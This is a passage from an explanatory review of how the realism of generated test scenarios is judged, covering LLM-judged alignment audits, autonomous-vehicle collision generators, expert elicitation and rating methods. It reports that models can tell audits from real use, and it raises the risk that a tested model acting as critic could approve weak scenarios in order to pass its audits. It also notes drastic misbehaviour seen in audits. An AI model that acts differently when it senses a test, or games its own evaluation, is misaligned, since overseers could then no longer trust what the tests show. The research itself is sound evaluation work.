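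The target win rate for a severe scenario is therefore the rate that real severe records get from the same judge, not 50%. If real harmful conversations win only 20% of their pairs against the reference set, then a generated conversation about the same subject that also wins 20% is as natural as the real ones. The 19.3% for the high-stakes audit is hard to interpret without the rate for real severe records. The choice of reference set also matters, because a judge comparing severe scenarios with routine coding sessions can do well just by choosing the more dramatic transcript as the fake.

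The judge's reasons help to separate prejudice from evidence. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion to the work by Kissane and colleagues, gave the auditor a model that had seen many real user messages and could imitate them. The win rate of the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, which means this judge could barely tell it from a real one. The win rate of whole audits did not improve. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour less often, in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but it kept citing the harmful subject and the tidy way the story escalated.

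When the judge mistook a real conversation for the audit, it often cited the harmful subject matter but rarely a tidy story. A tidy story is therefore a real flaw in the audits, because real conversations seldom have one. Harmful subject matter is a poor clue, because the judge also cites it for real conversations. An analyst who reads only the verdicts would confuse the two and might reject a scenario for being grim.

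### Order effects and separate ratings

The win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the two transcripts. A replication in spring 2026 compared ten Petri audits, from two kinds of high-stakes test, with ten WildChat conversations, and showed each pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second. For Claude Opus 4.5 the difference was 7 to 9 points. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 judged a transcript to be a carefully built test when it came first and genuine research work when it came second.

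Showing every pair in both orders balances this bias but does not remove its effect on the win rate. A judge that always picked the second transcript would give every audit a win rate of 50%, the same rate expected if audits were indistinguishable from real transcripts. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 40% of pairs regardless of content, and correctly identifies the real one in the rest. The audits then win 20% of pairs, even though the judge never found one convincing.

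The replication also had the same judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No audit's average rating was higher than that of any real conversation, so the ratings imply a win rate of 0%. In the balanced pairs, Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit 28% to 45% of the time, and Opus 4.5 picked it 4.4% to 7% of the time. The separate ratings deserve more weight here under the principle of the best judge, because they sorted the two sets perfectly, showing that the difference was detectable. The sample was small, and the audits were longer than the conversations, which may have helped the judges.

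This casts some doubt on Kissane and colleagues' 32.8%, because Sonnet 4.5 was their judge too. Sonnet 4.5 had the same bias toward the second transcript when the audits drew on the real material. In a pilot of 50 comparisons with such audits, Opus 4.5 never picked the audit, even when the audit was in the favoured second position. But these were high-stakes audits, which also did badly in the original work. The rise from 4.6% is still informative because the judge was the same before and after, but the level it reached is not.

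### Critique refinement

Later work uses the tested model to improve the audits. In the *critique refinement* method of Ahlqvist and colleagues (September 2026), the auditor drafts its next move, and a second copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks whichever version looks more like real use. Before each move, the strongest variant in their main experiments runs four of these chains in parallel, with two revisions each, and then a knockout tournament between the four winners.

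| Tested model, also the judge | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every win rate in the table stays well below 50%, so the models could still usually pick out the audit. The one exception came from an earlier version of the method, where the win rate rose from 66% to 83% with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as target and judge. Reversing that judge's answers would identify the audit 83% of the time, so the high win rate shows a detectable difference and doesn't show that the audits are more realistic than real conversations. In the same experiment, the standard audits won only 12% of the time when judged by Sonnet 4.6 and 3% when judged by Opus 4.7, both stronger models. A win rate therefore depends on the judge and the reference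 set as much as on the scenario, and the same audit will look less natural to next year's model.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside the real software that surrounds coding agents, such as Claude Code, instead of a simulation. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding audits from 9% to 21%, but the other models gained much less. Combining the real software with critique refinement gave the best result for every model. To test how much of the remaining gap came from the subject matter, they started audits with the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the session it imitated. Neither method alone raised the win rate above 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The tasks were real and mostly mundane, so something in the simulated environment still let the judge tell the audits from real sessions.

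Using the tested model as critic and judge is risky because it could approve unconvincing scenarios in order to pass its audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not study this but saw no sign of it in the models' reasoning. A more ordinary problem is that the method optimises against the same model that awards the final score, so the search can end up exploiting that model's mistakes. The gains persisted in initial experiments with other models as judges, which is somewhat reassuring.

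Refinement also changed what the audits tested. The auditor drifted from its seed, most of all with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's critiques took the purpose of the audit into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Win rates also rose in audits that stayed on their subject, so drift does not explain the gains. Misbehaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. In standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour had been a drastic reaction to one heavy-handed combination of circumstances, and the refined audits never produced that combination.

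Whether this counts as progress depends on how often such circumstances arise in real use, which the win rate does not measure. If they never arise, the refined audits removed a false alarm. If they arise, but rarely, the critic may have removed a real danger because it looked staged, the same mistake Sonnet 4.5 made with real harmful conversations.

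## Whether the failure was possible and avoidable

Testers can reject some scenarios without estimating a probability or consulting a judge. These include scenarios that break a physical or logical limit. If the testers are looking for flaws in a self-driving car, they also include crashes that no competent driver could have prevented.

### Limits on motion and logic

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) present CARS, a generator of collisions, in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They check the attacking car's path against three limits: 7 m/s² for speeding up or braking, 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration, and 12.65 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. CARS's attackers broke a limit in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 36% for attackers from STRIVE, which searches a learned traffic model.

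These limits come from vehicle regulations and are stricter than the physical limits. A driver who brakes hard on a dry road can slow down at more than 7 m/s², so an attacker that makes an emergency stop fails the check. Calculating jerk directly from recorded positions also magnifies centimetre errors about a thousandfold, so even smooth driving appears to have a jerk of about 20 m/s³. Xiao and colleagues smooth the paths first. Without this step, the check would reject ordinary driving as impossible.

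Logical checks can run before any simulation. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a description, such as a car in front braking hard, into a formal specification, a list of exact conditions on what each vehicle does and when. A program then rejects the specification if the tested car responds to an attack that is not yet visible, if a vehicle cannot reach a required speed or acceleration, or if the original scene already meets the attack condition. The program rejected 111 of 698 first drafts. Those 111 drafts produced 3 valid scenarios when the check was skipped and 15 after the language models repaired them.

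A hard rule can itself be wrong. In 408 of the 543 failed attempts that reached the solver, the conditions the solver could not satisfy included one about staying on the road. Typically, the draft required a crossing or turning car to stay on the tested car's own road from the start, which is impossible at a junction.

The retailer can write similar rules. No agent may act on a message it has not received, and pallets that leave one warehouse must be on a lorry or in another warehouse. Scenarios A and B satisfy both rules, so the rules do not help to choose between them.

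### The competent and careful driver

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on motorways without further input from the driver. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A situation counts as unpreventable if a simulated competent and careful human driver crashes in it. The regulation's guidance offers two models of this driver and covers three situations: a car cuts in, a car leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car in front brakes suddenly.

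One of them, here called the threshold model, represents a driver who notices a cut-in when the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver then brakes at about 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.

The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently in advance. It compares the gap between the cars with two distances:

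safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

*v* is the driver's speed and *u* the other car's, both in metres per second. Each distance is roughly the gap the driver needs to stop in time if the other car suddenly brakes at 7 m/s². The safe distance assumes comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and leaves 2 metres to spare, while the unsafe distance assumes full braking at 6 m/s². The model subtracts 2 metres from the actual gap. If the result lies between the two distances, the driver brakes at a matching fraction of 4 m/s². A similar calculation adds harder braking when a collision is imminent.

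Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another cuts in 90 metres ahead at 20 m/s. The safe distance is 108 metres and the unsafe distance is 69 metres. The reduced gap of 88 metres is about halfway between them, so the fuzzy model brakes at 2.1 m/s². The threshold model does not brake until the gap shrinks to 20 metres, and then it brakes hard.

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which proposed the fuzzy model for the regulation, reports that this kind of anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable situations. One model can therefore judge a cut-in collision preventable when the other does not.

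Neither model matches real drivers closely. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) reconstructed 38 real near-crashes in which a driver braked to avoid a car cutting in, then put each model in that driver's place. The threshold model crashed in three cases and usually braked later than the human had. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 cases, and Olleja and colleagues judged it overly careful.

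The drivers have a perfect record because the sample includes only near-crashes and excludes distracted drivers. The three crashes still matter, because a tester using the threshold model as the reference would call those situations unpreventable, even though a human driver avoided a crash in each one.

### How many of CARS's collisions were avoidable

Xiao and colleagues replay each collision with a reference driver in place of the tested system. The attacker repeats its path exactly, while the reference driver follows the tested car's path and can only brake. If braking avoids the crash, they count the collision against the tested system.

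Their main reference driver is the fuzzy model. They repeat the test with a model from the Japanese car industry and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. The table shows the share of collisions that each reference driver avoided. Its last three rows cover rival generators on the same city streets. SafeSim generates traffic with a diffusion model, and Bezier-CAT uses fixed rules to plot an interception course.

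| Generator and traffic | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

SafeSim, the best competing method, reached 44.8%, about half of CARS's main figure. That works out to only 13 of 29 collisions, so SafeSim's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%, still well below CARS's.

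The published reward for CARS's attackers has no term for the reference driver. This makes the 88.7% more trustworthy, because an attacker trained directly against the fuzzy model could have learned to exploit its mistakes. The attackers are rewarded for closing in steadily and for hitting the target, which favours drawn-out approaches that leave time to brake.

On city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the collisions and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24% count as avoidable depends on which reference driver is used. The drop to 57.5% on the roundabout may also be due more to the reference drivers than to the collisions. Many conflicts there come from the side, where a driver might escape by steering, and none of the three models can steer.

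Xiao and colleagues prove that at least 88.7% of the collisions could have been avoided by some driver. The fuzzy model is one possible driver, so any collision it avoids is avoidable, and a driver who can also steer may avoid more. The proof assumes the attacker's path is fixed, although a real driver in the attacker's place might react when the car ahead or alongside brakes.

The bound does not apply to ordinary drivers. If the fuzzy model brakes earlier than attentive humans do, as Olleja and colleagues found, some of the 88.7% may be collisions that most attentive humans would also have had. A developer can use the figure as it stands to judge whether better software would help, but a court cannot use it to judge whether the car drove worse than a person.

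### Avoidable by any driver at all

A generator can also build avoidability into the search. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, did this by limiting how far an attacker may go. They define a function *h* of the traffic situation that is negative while the tested car keeps a minimum distance from every other vehicle and positive when it does not. The value of a starting situation *s* is

V(s) = min over ways of driving [ max over time h(s_t) ]

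The inner part finds the worst moment of a drive, and the outer part picks the way of driving whose worst moment is least bad. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving keeps the car clear throughout. Chen and colleagues call the set of all such situations the largest feasible region. Their attacker is rewarded only while the tested car is inside this region and will still be inside it a moment later. Otherwise, training pushes the attacker to reduce the danger.

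They could not calculate V exactly, so they trained a network to estimate it from recorded drives. The drives came from several driving systems, since one system's drives would show only the escapes that system uses. The method produced more near-misses than ordinary simulated traffic and far fewer unavoidable collisions than an attacker without the limit. An attacker can still exploit the network's errors by seeking out situations it wrongly marks as escapable.

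Requiring only that an escape exists is also a weak test, because finding the escape may take reflexes or foresight that no driver has. Zeng and colleagues therefore make the tested car keep to its original movements until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible. Their solver uses the attacker's future path to find a response, and a real driver would not have that information, so they also tried simple braking within the lane, which doesn't use it. Braking avoided a collision in all 284 of their valid scenarios, which came from 400 attempts.

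Many of these attacks were mild, since the braking never had to exceed 2 m/s², half of what the regulation treats as comfortable. This is partly because the solver makes the smallest change to the original scene that meets the specification. In the tests with a braking car in front on city streets, the median response needed was 0.5 m/s². When Zeng and colleagues required harder attacks, the median rose to 2.0 m/s², but the number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 per 100 attempts because fewer of the attacks could be avoided.

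They then tested two learned driving systems on avoidable scenarios, counting a failure when the system caused a collision or left the road. On city streets, Diffusion Planner failed in 6% of the scenarios, compared with 0% of the same scenes without the attack. Flow Planner failed in 17%, compared with 2%. In the braking test, Flow Planner failed in 42% of cases in the harder version and 13% of the same cases in the milder version. Braking would have prevented these collisions, so they are good evidence of flaws in the software.

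The scenes the solver changed are weaker evidence of what happens on roads. On city streets, the attackers' accelerations differed from recorded driving about twice as much after the changes as before.

### Where the criterion misleads

Unavoidable failures can be common, like the cars hit from behind at traffic lights, and preparing for them can be worth more than preventing avoidable ones. Suppose that, one year in ten, a fire at a supplier empties the retailer's shelves and costs it £2 million, however it orders stock. A reserve warehouse that halved the loss would be worth £100,000 a year. Preventing an avoidable spiral of orders that costs the same but happens once in 200 years is worth at most £10,000 a year. A filter that keeps only avoidable failures would discard the fire.

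According to the regulation's guidance, automated systems may prevent some collisions that a human could not. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* notes that a system can still reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid.

Whether a failure counts as avoidable also depends on when the reference driver takes over. In the CARS replay, the reference inherits the tested car's speed and path. If the tested car was already going too fast for a blind bend, even a perfect braking response may come too late, and the collision will count as unavoidable even though a careful driver would have approached more slowly. In Chen and colleagues' maps of the feasible region, the region with no escape likewise grows as the tested car goes faster.

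Avoidability is harder to judge for interacting AI agents because they have no agreed reference operator. A human stock manager is an obvious candidate for the retailer, but in scenario B the agents finish before any employee notices. Almost every fast failure would count as unavoidable if the reference operator had human reaction times, while almost every failure would count as avoidable if the operator read every message instantly.

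The retailer must also decide how many agents to replace. Suppose three agents each order 200 pallets too many, and the failure threshold is a total excess of 500. Replacing any one of them with a careful operator reduces the excess from 600 to 400, so each agent could have prevented the failure alone. If each orders 300 too many, replacing one leaves an excess of 600, which is still a failure. No agent looks responsible, although replacing all three would have prevented it. This question does not arise in CARS, which replaces one car and uses one attacker at a time.

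Replaying the log doesn't solve the problem either, because the other agents' recorded replies no longer make sense once a careful operator sends different messages. The retailer has to run those agents again, and they may fail in a new way. The comparison then reflects both the operator's skill and the other agents' reactions to it.

A simple written rule could still serve as the reference. For example, each shop could order enough to bring its stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed level. This rule would avoid the failure in scenario A, which happens because the agents reorder goods that are already in transit. The retailer would also have to check that the rule keeps the shelves full on busy days, because even a rule that never ordered anything would avoid overstocking.

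## Ratings by domain experts and by language models

A written rule covers only the cases its author thought of. People who run warehouses and message networks know things that are not in the retailer's rules or logs.

Domain experts may know how a strange-looking scenario could arise. Scenario B, in which demand surges while messages are fast, looks strange in the logs, but a network engineer may know that this happens when the company rents extra servers for a sale. Experts may also know of limits that the simulator leaves out. Perhaps the supplier never delivers more than 120 pallets a day, or the finance department has to approve any order above £50,000. Either limit could stop B's spiral of orders before the warehouses fill up. A manager might then add that finance staff approve everything unread in December, which makes the failure possible again.

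Details like these are more useful than a verdict that B "seems unlikely", because the tester can build them into the simulator and run B again. But sometimes the tester needs a number that isn't in any log, such as how many pallets the agents could order before an employee noticed.

### Weighting experts by their record

Experts will give different numbers, and the most confident expert may not be the most accurate. Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* at Delft University of Technology around 1990 to decide how much each expert's answer should count.

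The analyst first writes ten or more seed questions, whose answers the analyst can look up but the experts don't know by heart. The retailer could ask how many pallets were in transit on a particular day last March, or how many minutes its longest network outage lasted. The analyst then adds the target questions, whose answers nobody knows. Each expert works alone and gives three values for every question: a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

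The three values create four ranges. If an expert judges uncertainty well, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. The analyst measures the mismatch on the seed questions as

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the expected share of answers in range i and sᵢ is the actual share. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that somebody who judges uncertainty perfectly would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. (With N seed questions, the analyst finds it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

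Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall into the expert's four ranges. The mismatch is then 0.044 and the accuracy score is 0.83. An overconfident colleague gives ranges that are too narrow, so the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The colleague's mismatch is 0.75 and the accuracy score is 0.002.

An expert could get a high accuracy score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the analyst multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. The product is the expert's weight, except that an expert whose accuracy score is below a cutoff gets zero weight. The answer to each target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

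Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the weights in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the rest. On a measure that combines accuracy with information, the weighted average beat a plain average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. It scored higher because it was about twice as informative, though it was somewhat less accurate. Seed questions also test only knowledge of things that have already happened, and an expert who is good at estimating outages may not know what AI agents do during one.

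### Added detail makes a scenario seem more probable

A tester who shows experts the scenario without taking these steps runs into a well-documented bias. People often judge a scenario more probable when it includes more details, which psychologists call the *conjunction effect*. Added details can never make a scenario more probable, because two events together are never more probable than either one alone.

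In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

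The forecasters also rated the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and of the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. A group of 245 students rated the probability of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

No forecaster saw both versions, so the experiment does not show that any of them held contradictory beliefs. Those who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14% was too low and the longer version supplied a possibility they had missed. In another experiment, however, 115 students compared two statements about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% judged it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different,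 unrelated man, only 29% of another group made the error. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the link between cause and effect produces much of the error. People find it easier to judge how probable the effect is given the cause than how probable the two are together, and the higher figure pulls their estimate up.

This matters for adversarial search because its output is a detailed chain of causes and effects. Tversky and Kahneman warned that such scenarios also make outcomes reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A spiral of orders that needs six steps, each with a 90% chance, has a 53% chance of happening. A breakdown that could come from any of 75 unrelated faults, each with a 1% chance, is equally likely, but any one story about it sounds far-fetched. They still thought scenarios could stimulate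 the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

Later studies mostly confirm the conjunction fallacy but show that paying people for correct answers or letting them consult each other can reduce it. One objection was that participants might not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues asked people to bet instead, and the errors were just as frequent. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, in which a woman called Linda is described in a way that fits a feminist better than a bank teller, and many people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Small payments for correct answers lowered the error rate, and letting participants consult each other lowered it greatly, especially in groups of three.

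A preregistered replication by Wong, Cheng, Feldman and colleagues, with 1,032 participants, found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James, so the effect depends on the content of the story. None of these studies repeated the Istanbul design with professional forecasters.

The retailer can avoid most of the problem by asking experts about the outcome first. They estimate how many days in 10,000 would end with at least 500 unwanted pallets, by any route, and then what share of those days would follow B's route. Multiplying the two gives a probability for B that can't exceed the probability of the outcome. Discussion in groups of three should also help, if Charness and colleagues' result carries over to experts.

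### What human realism ratings measure

Most benchmarks for AI models use a much simpler method than Cooke's. A few people read each scenario and score it without a real record for comparison.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models will harm people to reach a business goal, such as a higher crop yield. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 25 annotators answered the question "How realistic does this situation seem?" on a scale from 1 (not at all realistic) to 5 (extremely realistic). Scenarios with harm to people averaged 4.0, and control scenarios, with harm only to objects such as furniture, averaged 3.4.

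These averages rest on few ratings. Each annotator in the main study rated one scenario for realism, and three annotators had rated five each in a preliminary study, which makes about 40 ratings at most for a benchmark of 2,440 scenarios. The annotators included psychotherapists, social workers, PhD students and CEOs, while the scenarios covered farming, insurance, construction and eight other fields. The instructions also told them to judge the general setting and ignore the two options that the AI had to choose between. A rating of 4.0 therefore suggests that an AI could plausibly manage a farm, but it doesn't show that the AI would ever have to choose between injuring workers and missing its target, which is what the benchmark tests.

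High agreement between raters can also be misleading. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for AI agents, two annotators checked 160 scenarios for realism, correct labelling and tool design. Of their 320 judgements, 307 were passes, and they agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%). The 13 failures all fell on the 13 scenarios where they disagreed, so the annotators never rejected the same scenario. Two annotators who each rejected about 4% of scenarios at random would also agree about 92% of the time, so the published agreement is no evidence that either of them could recognise a bad scenario.

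### Language models as raters

A search can produce thousands of scenarios, far more than experts can read, so researchers increasingly ask language models to rate them. *Reality Bites* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach. The researchers took 64 driving scenarios from DeepScenario, the dataset of simulated driving that Song and colleagues compared with real collisions, and made 512 variants by changing the other car's position, rotation, speed or turning speed by 1%. Three now-obsolete models judged each scenario ten times. GPT-3.5 rated them realistic 79.5% of the time, Llama2-13B 65.7% and Mistral-7B 47.0%.

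Wu and colleagues counted every answer of "realistic" as correct, because the original scenarios came from a generator with realism constraints and they had replayed all the variants themselves. Since the test contained no unrealistic scenarios, a program that always answered "realistic" would have scored 100%. The test measured how often the models wrongly rejected a scenario, but a tester who filters the output of a search also needs to know how often the models wrongly accept one. Some of the variants were also sizeable changes. Wu and colleagues multiplied map coordinates by 1.01 or 0.99, so a car 273 metres from the map's origin moved by 2.7 metres, most of the width of a lane.

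*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) included real examples and used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The study used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from a car on clear days, and the judges accepted or rejected each edited image. They accepted 94.8% of the images from the best method, an image-editing model from Alibaba, compared with 26.3% for the best of the older, rule-based methods.

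The judges also saw real photographs of bad weather, and accepted 93.3% of those showing rain and 91.7% of those showing snow. They may have rejected some because light rain is hard to see. The acceptance rate for real photographs is therefore a better standard for edited images than 100%, just as real harmful conversations are a better standard in pairwise tests of AI audits. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the judges also checked whether an edited image had kept the rest of the scene intact.

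To measure agreement, Ruck and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 between Claude and Gemini.

The low kappa values come almost entirely from Gemini's low acceptance rate. Claude accepted 75.9% of the edited images and Gemini only 43.8%, so they disagreed on at least 32% of them. If the kappas cover the same images, the highest possible kappa was 0.40 for Claude and Gemini, which reached 0.37, and 0.46 for GPT-4o and Gemini, which reached 0.45. Gemini must therefore have accepted almost only images that the others also accepted. The judges largely agreed on which images looked better but applied different thresholds for accepting them.

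That explains why the acceptance rates changed depending on which judges Ruck and colleagues included, but the ranking of the best methods did not. They recommend using the scores only to rank methods. They did not check any of the scores against human ratings, so the judges might also all be making the same mistake. Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real photographs, more than either of the other judges. By the principle of the best judge, its stricter ratings of the edited images deserve the most weight, although it may have rejected some images because of changes to the scene.

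### Checks against people

In *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that maintain industrial machines, subject experts and Claude Sonnet 4.0 rated the same 30 scenarios on the same four-point scales. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers often require at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.71 for whether the reference answers were correct but only 0.55 for realism, which the model systematically rated higher than the experts did.

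Agreement among models is a poor substitute for such a check. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on the quality of legal reasoning. For comprehensiveness, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the humans. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The humans' disagreement explains part of this, because no judge can closely match an average of scores that are mostly noise, but the models still agreed on something that the humans did not see.

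There are more specific reasons to expect trouble with the output of a search:

- Language models' predictions separate possible events from impossible ones well when the possible events are typical. According to *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), this breaks down when the possible events are unusual and the wording gives no clue. A search for severe failures returns mostly unusual events.
- Models judging whether answers were harmful did little better than chance, on average, when the answers came from adversarial attacks, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found by comparing them with 6,642 human labels.
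- Models take phrases such as "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than people do (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested many models). A rubric that defines its scores with such words will mean different things to human and model raters, so it should use numbers.

Models can also show the conjunction effect, depending on how the question is worded. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev 500 times on a problem like Linda's and 500 times on an edited version with the same logic. Jev was right every time on the first and wrong every time on the second. It may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it.

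### Scoring occurrence and reproduction separately

A single realism score combines different kinds of faults. Under the rubric in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a model gives 10 to a scenario that is highly realistic with no obvious signs of a test, and 1 to one that is cartoonish or obviously a test. An ordinary situation with badly formatted tool results and an absurd situation with perfectly formatted ones could both get a middling score.

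Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, published in September, split the score in two. They study AI agents that work through a computer's command line, and they make a task harder by changing the computer without telling the agent. In one case, a planted script blocks the command that agents normally use to start a server. In another, a stray character in the first line of a script stops it from running, a familiar result of moving files between Windows and Linux. A model then scores each change on two scales, which in simplified form are:

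| Score | Could this condition arise in practice? | How faithfully does the test reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implausible, or something only a tester would create | Incoherent or unfaithful |
| 2 | Possible but contrived | Crude imitation with major artificial features |
| 3 | Plausible in some settings | Simplified, but keeps the main effect |
| 4 | A recognisable real change | Faithful, with minor simplifications |
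| 5 | A documented or widely known failure | The real mechanism, or very close to it |

If scenario B scored low on reproduction, the retailer should improve its simulator and run B again, but a better simulator would not help if B scored low on occurrence. However, the occurrence scale favours failures that somebody has already documented. It measures how recognisable a condition is, not how often it occurs, so a well-known fault that happens once in 20 years can score 5.

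The 345 modified tasks averaged 3.77 for occurrence and 4.44 for reproduction. No task scored 1 for occurrence, and only ten scored 2. GPT-5.5, which had also invented the changes, judged each task once. Singh and colleagues report no check of the scores against human ratings. They used the scores to balance the test sets, not to reject tasks, so errors would do limited harm there. The scores are weak evidence of realism, because either a good generator or a lenient judge would produce these averages, and the model in *PHMForge* was lenient about realism.

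Cooke's seed questions offer a way to tell these apart. The retailer could rewrite 20 real but odd incidents from its own records in the format of the generated scenarios, add 20 that its warehouse managers know could not happen, and mix them all in with the generated ones. A judge that scores both groups of 20 about equally should get no weight, however closely it agrees with other models. The real incidents should be unpublished, because a model might recognise a famous failure, just as Jev may have recognised Linda.

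## Trading severity against plausibility when there is a record of crises

These checks may leave the retailer with several possible scenarios, some disastrous but rare and others milder but more common. To choose among them, it needs a rule for how much extra severity makes up for a loss of plausibility. Bank supervisors have long worked with such rules. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, asks for stress scenarios that are plausible and severe and that suggest ways to reduce the risk. Breuer and colleagues designed their search within a fixed radius to make these requirements precise.

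### Three ways to set the balance

Breuer and colleagues limit how implausible a scenario can be and search for the most severe one within that limit. A tester can also subtract a penalty for implausibility from each scenario's severity and search for the highest score. Or the tester can fix a level of severity and search for the most plausible scenario that reaches it, which bankers call reverse stress testing.

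Suppose the severity of the retailer's failure is simply *x* + *y*, and the days follow the bell curve. With D as the Mahalanobis distance, every approach can return scenario A:

| Approach | What the search does | Setting that returns A |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility limit | Maximises x + y while D ≤ k | k = 3.35 |
| Penalty | Maximises x + y − λD²/2 | λ = 0.533 |
| Severity target | Minimises D while x + y ≥ τ | τ = 6 |

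They agree because of the shape of the bell curve. The sum *x* + *y* has a standard deviation of 1.79, so the worst day at distance D has a severity of 1.79 × D, and the two shocks are always equal on that day. Each setting corresponds to one point on the line of equal shocks, and a distance of 3.35 gives a severity of about 6.

The penalty is the least intuitive. Moving from A to (3.2, 3.2) raises the severity by 0.4 but the penalty by 0.413. Moving from A to (2.8, 2.8) lowers the penalty by 0.387 but the severity by 0.4, so A is the best compromise. The density is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so with a weight of 0.533 the tester accepts a scenario 2.7 times less likely only if it is at least 0.533 more severe.

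Few people could choose that number directly. A severity target is easier to choose when the harmful level is known, such as the retailer's 500 pallets. The aircraft search by Lee and colleagues works similarly, with a near collision as the target.

### Where the approaches disagree

The two methods can disagree when severity is not linear. Suppose the warehouses are full once *x* + *y* reaches 6, so that larger shocks do no more damage. A tester who sets the distance limit at 5 may get (2, 4), at a distance of 4.03. Scenario A is just as severe and 12 times as likely, but a search that only maximises severity does not favour it. Setting a severity target of 6 instead still returns A.

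Suppose the cost grows with the square of *x* + *y* on days when the sum is positive. The smallest penalty for a given sum also grows with the square of that sum. If the weight is below 6.4, the cost grows faster than the penalty, and the search moves toward ever more extreme days without limit. If the weight is above 6.4, the penalty grows faster, and the search returns the average day. No weight singles out A, but either a limit of 3.35 or a target cost of 36 still does.

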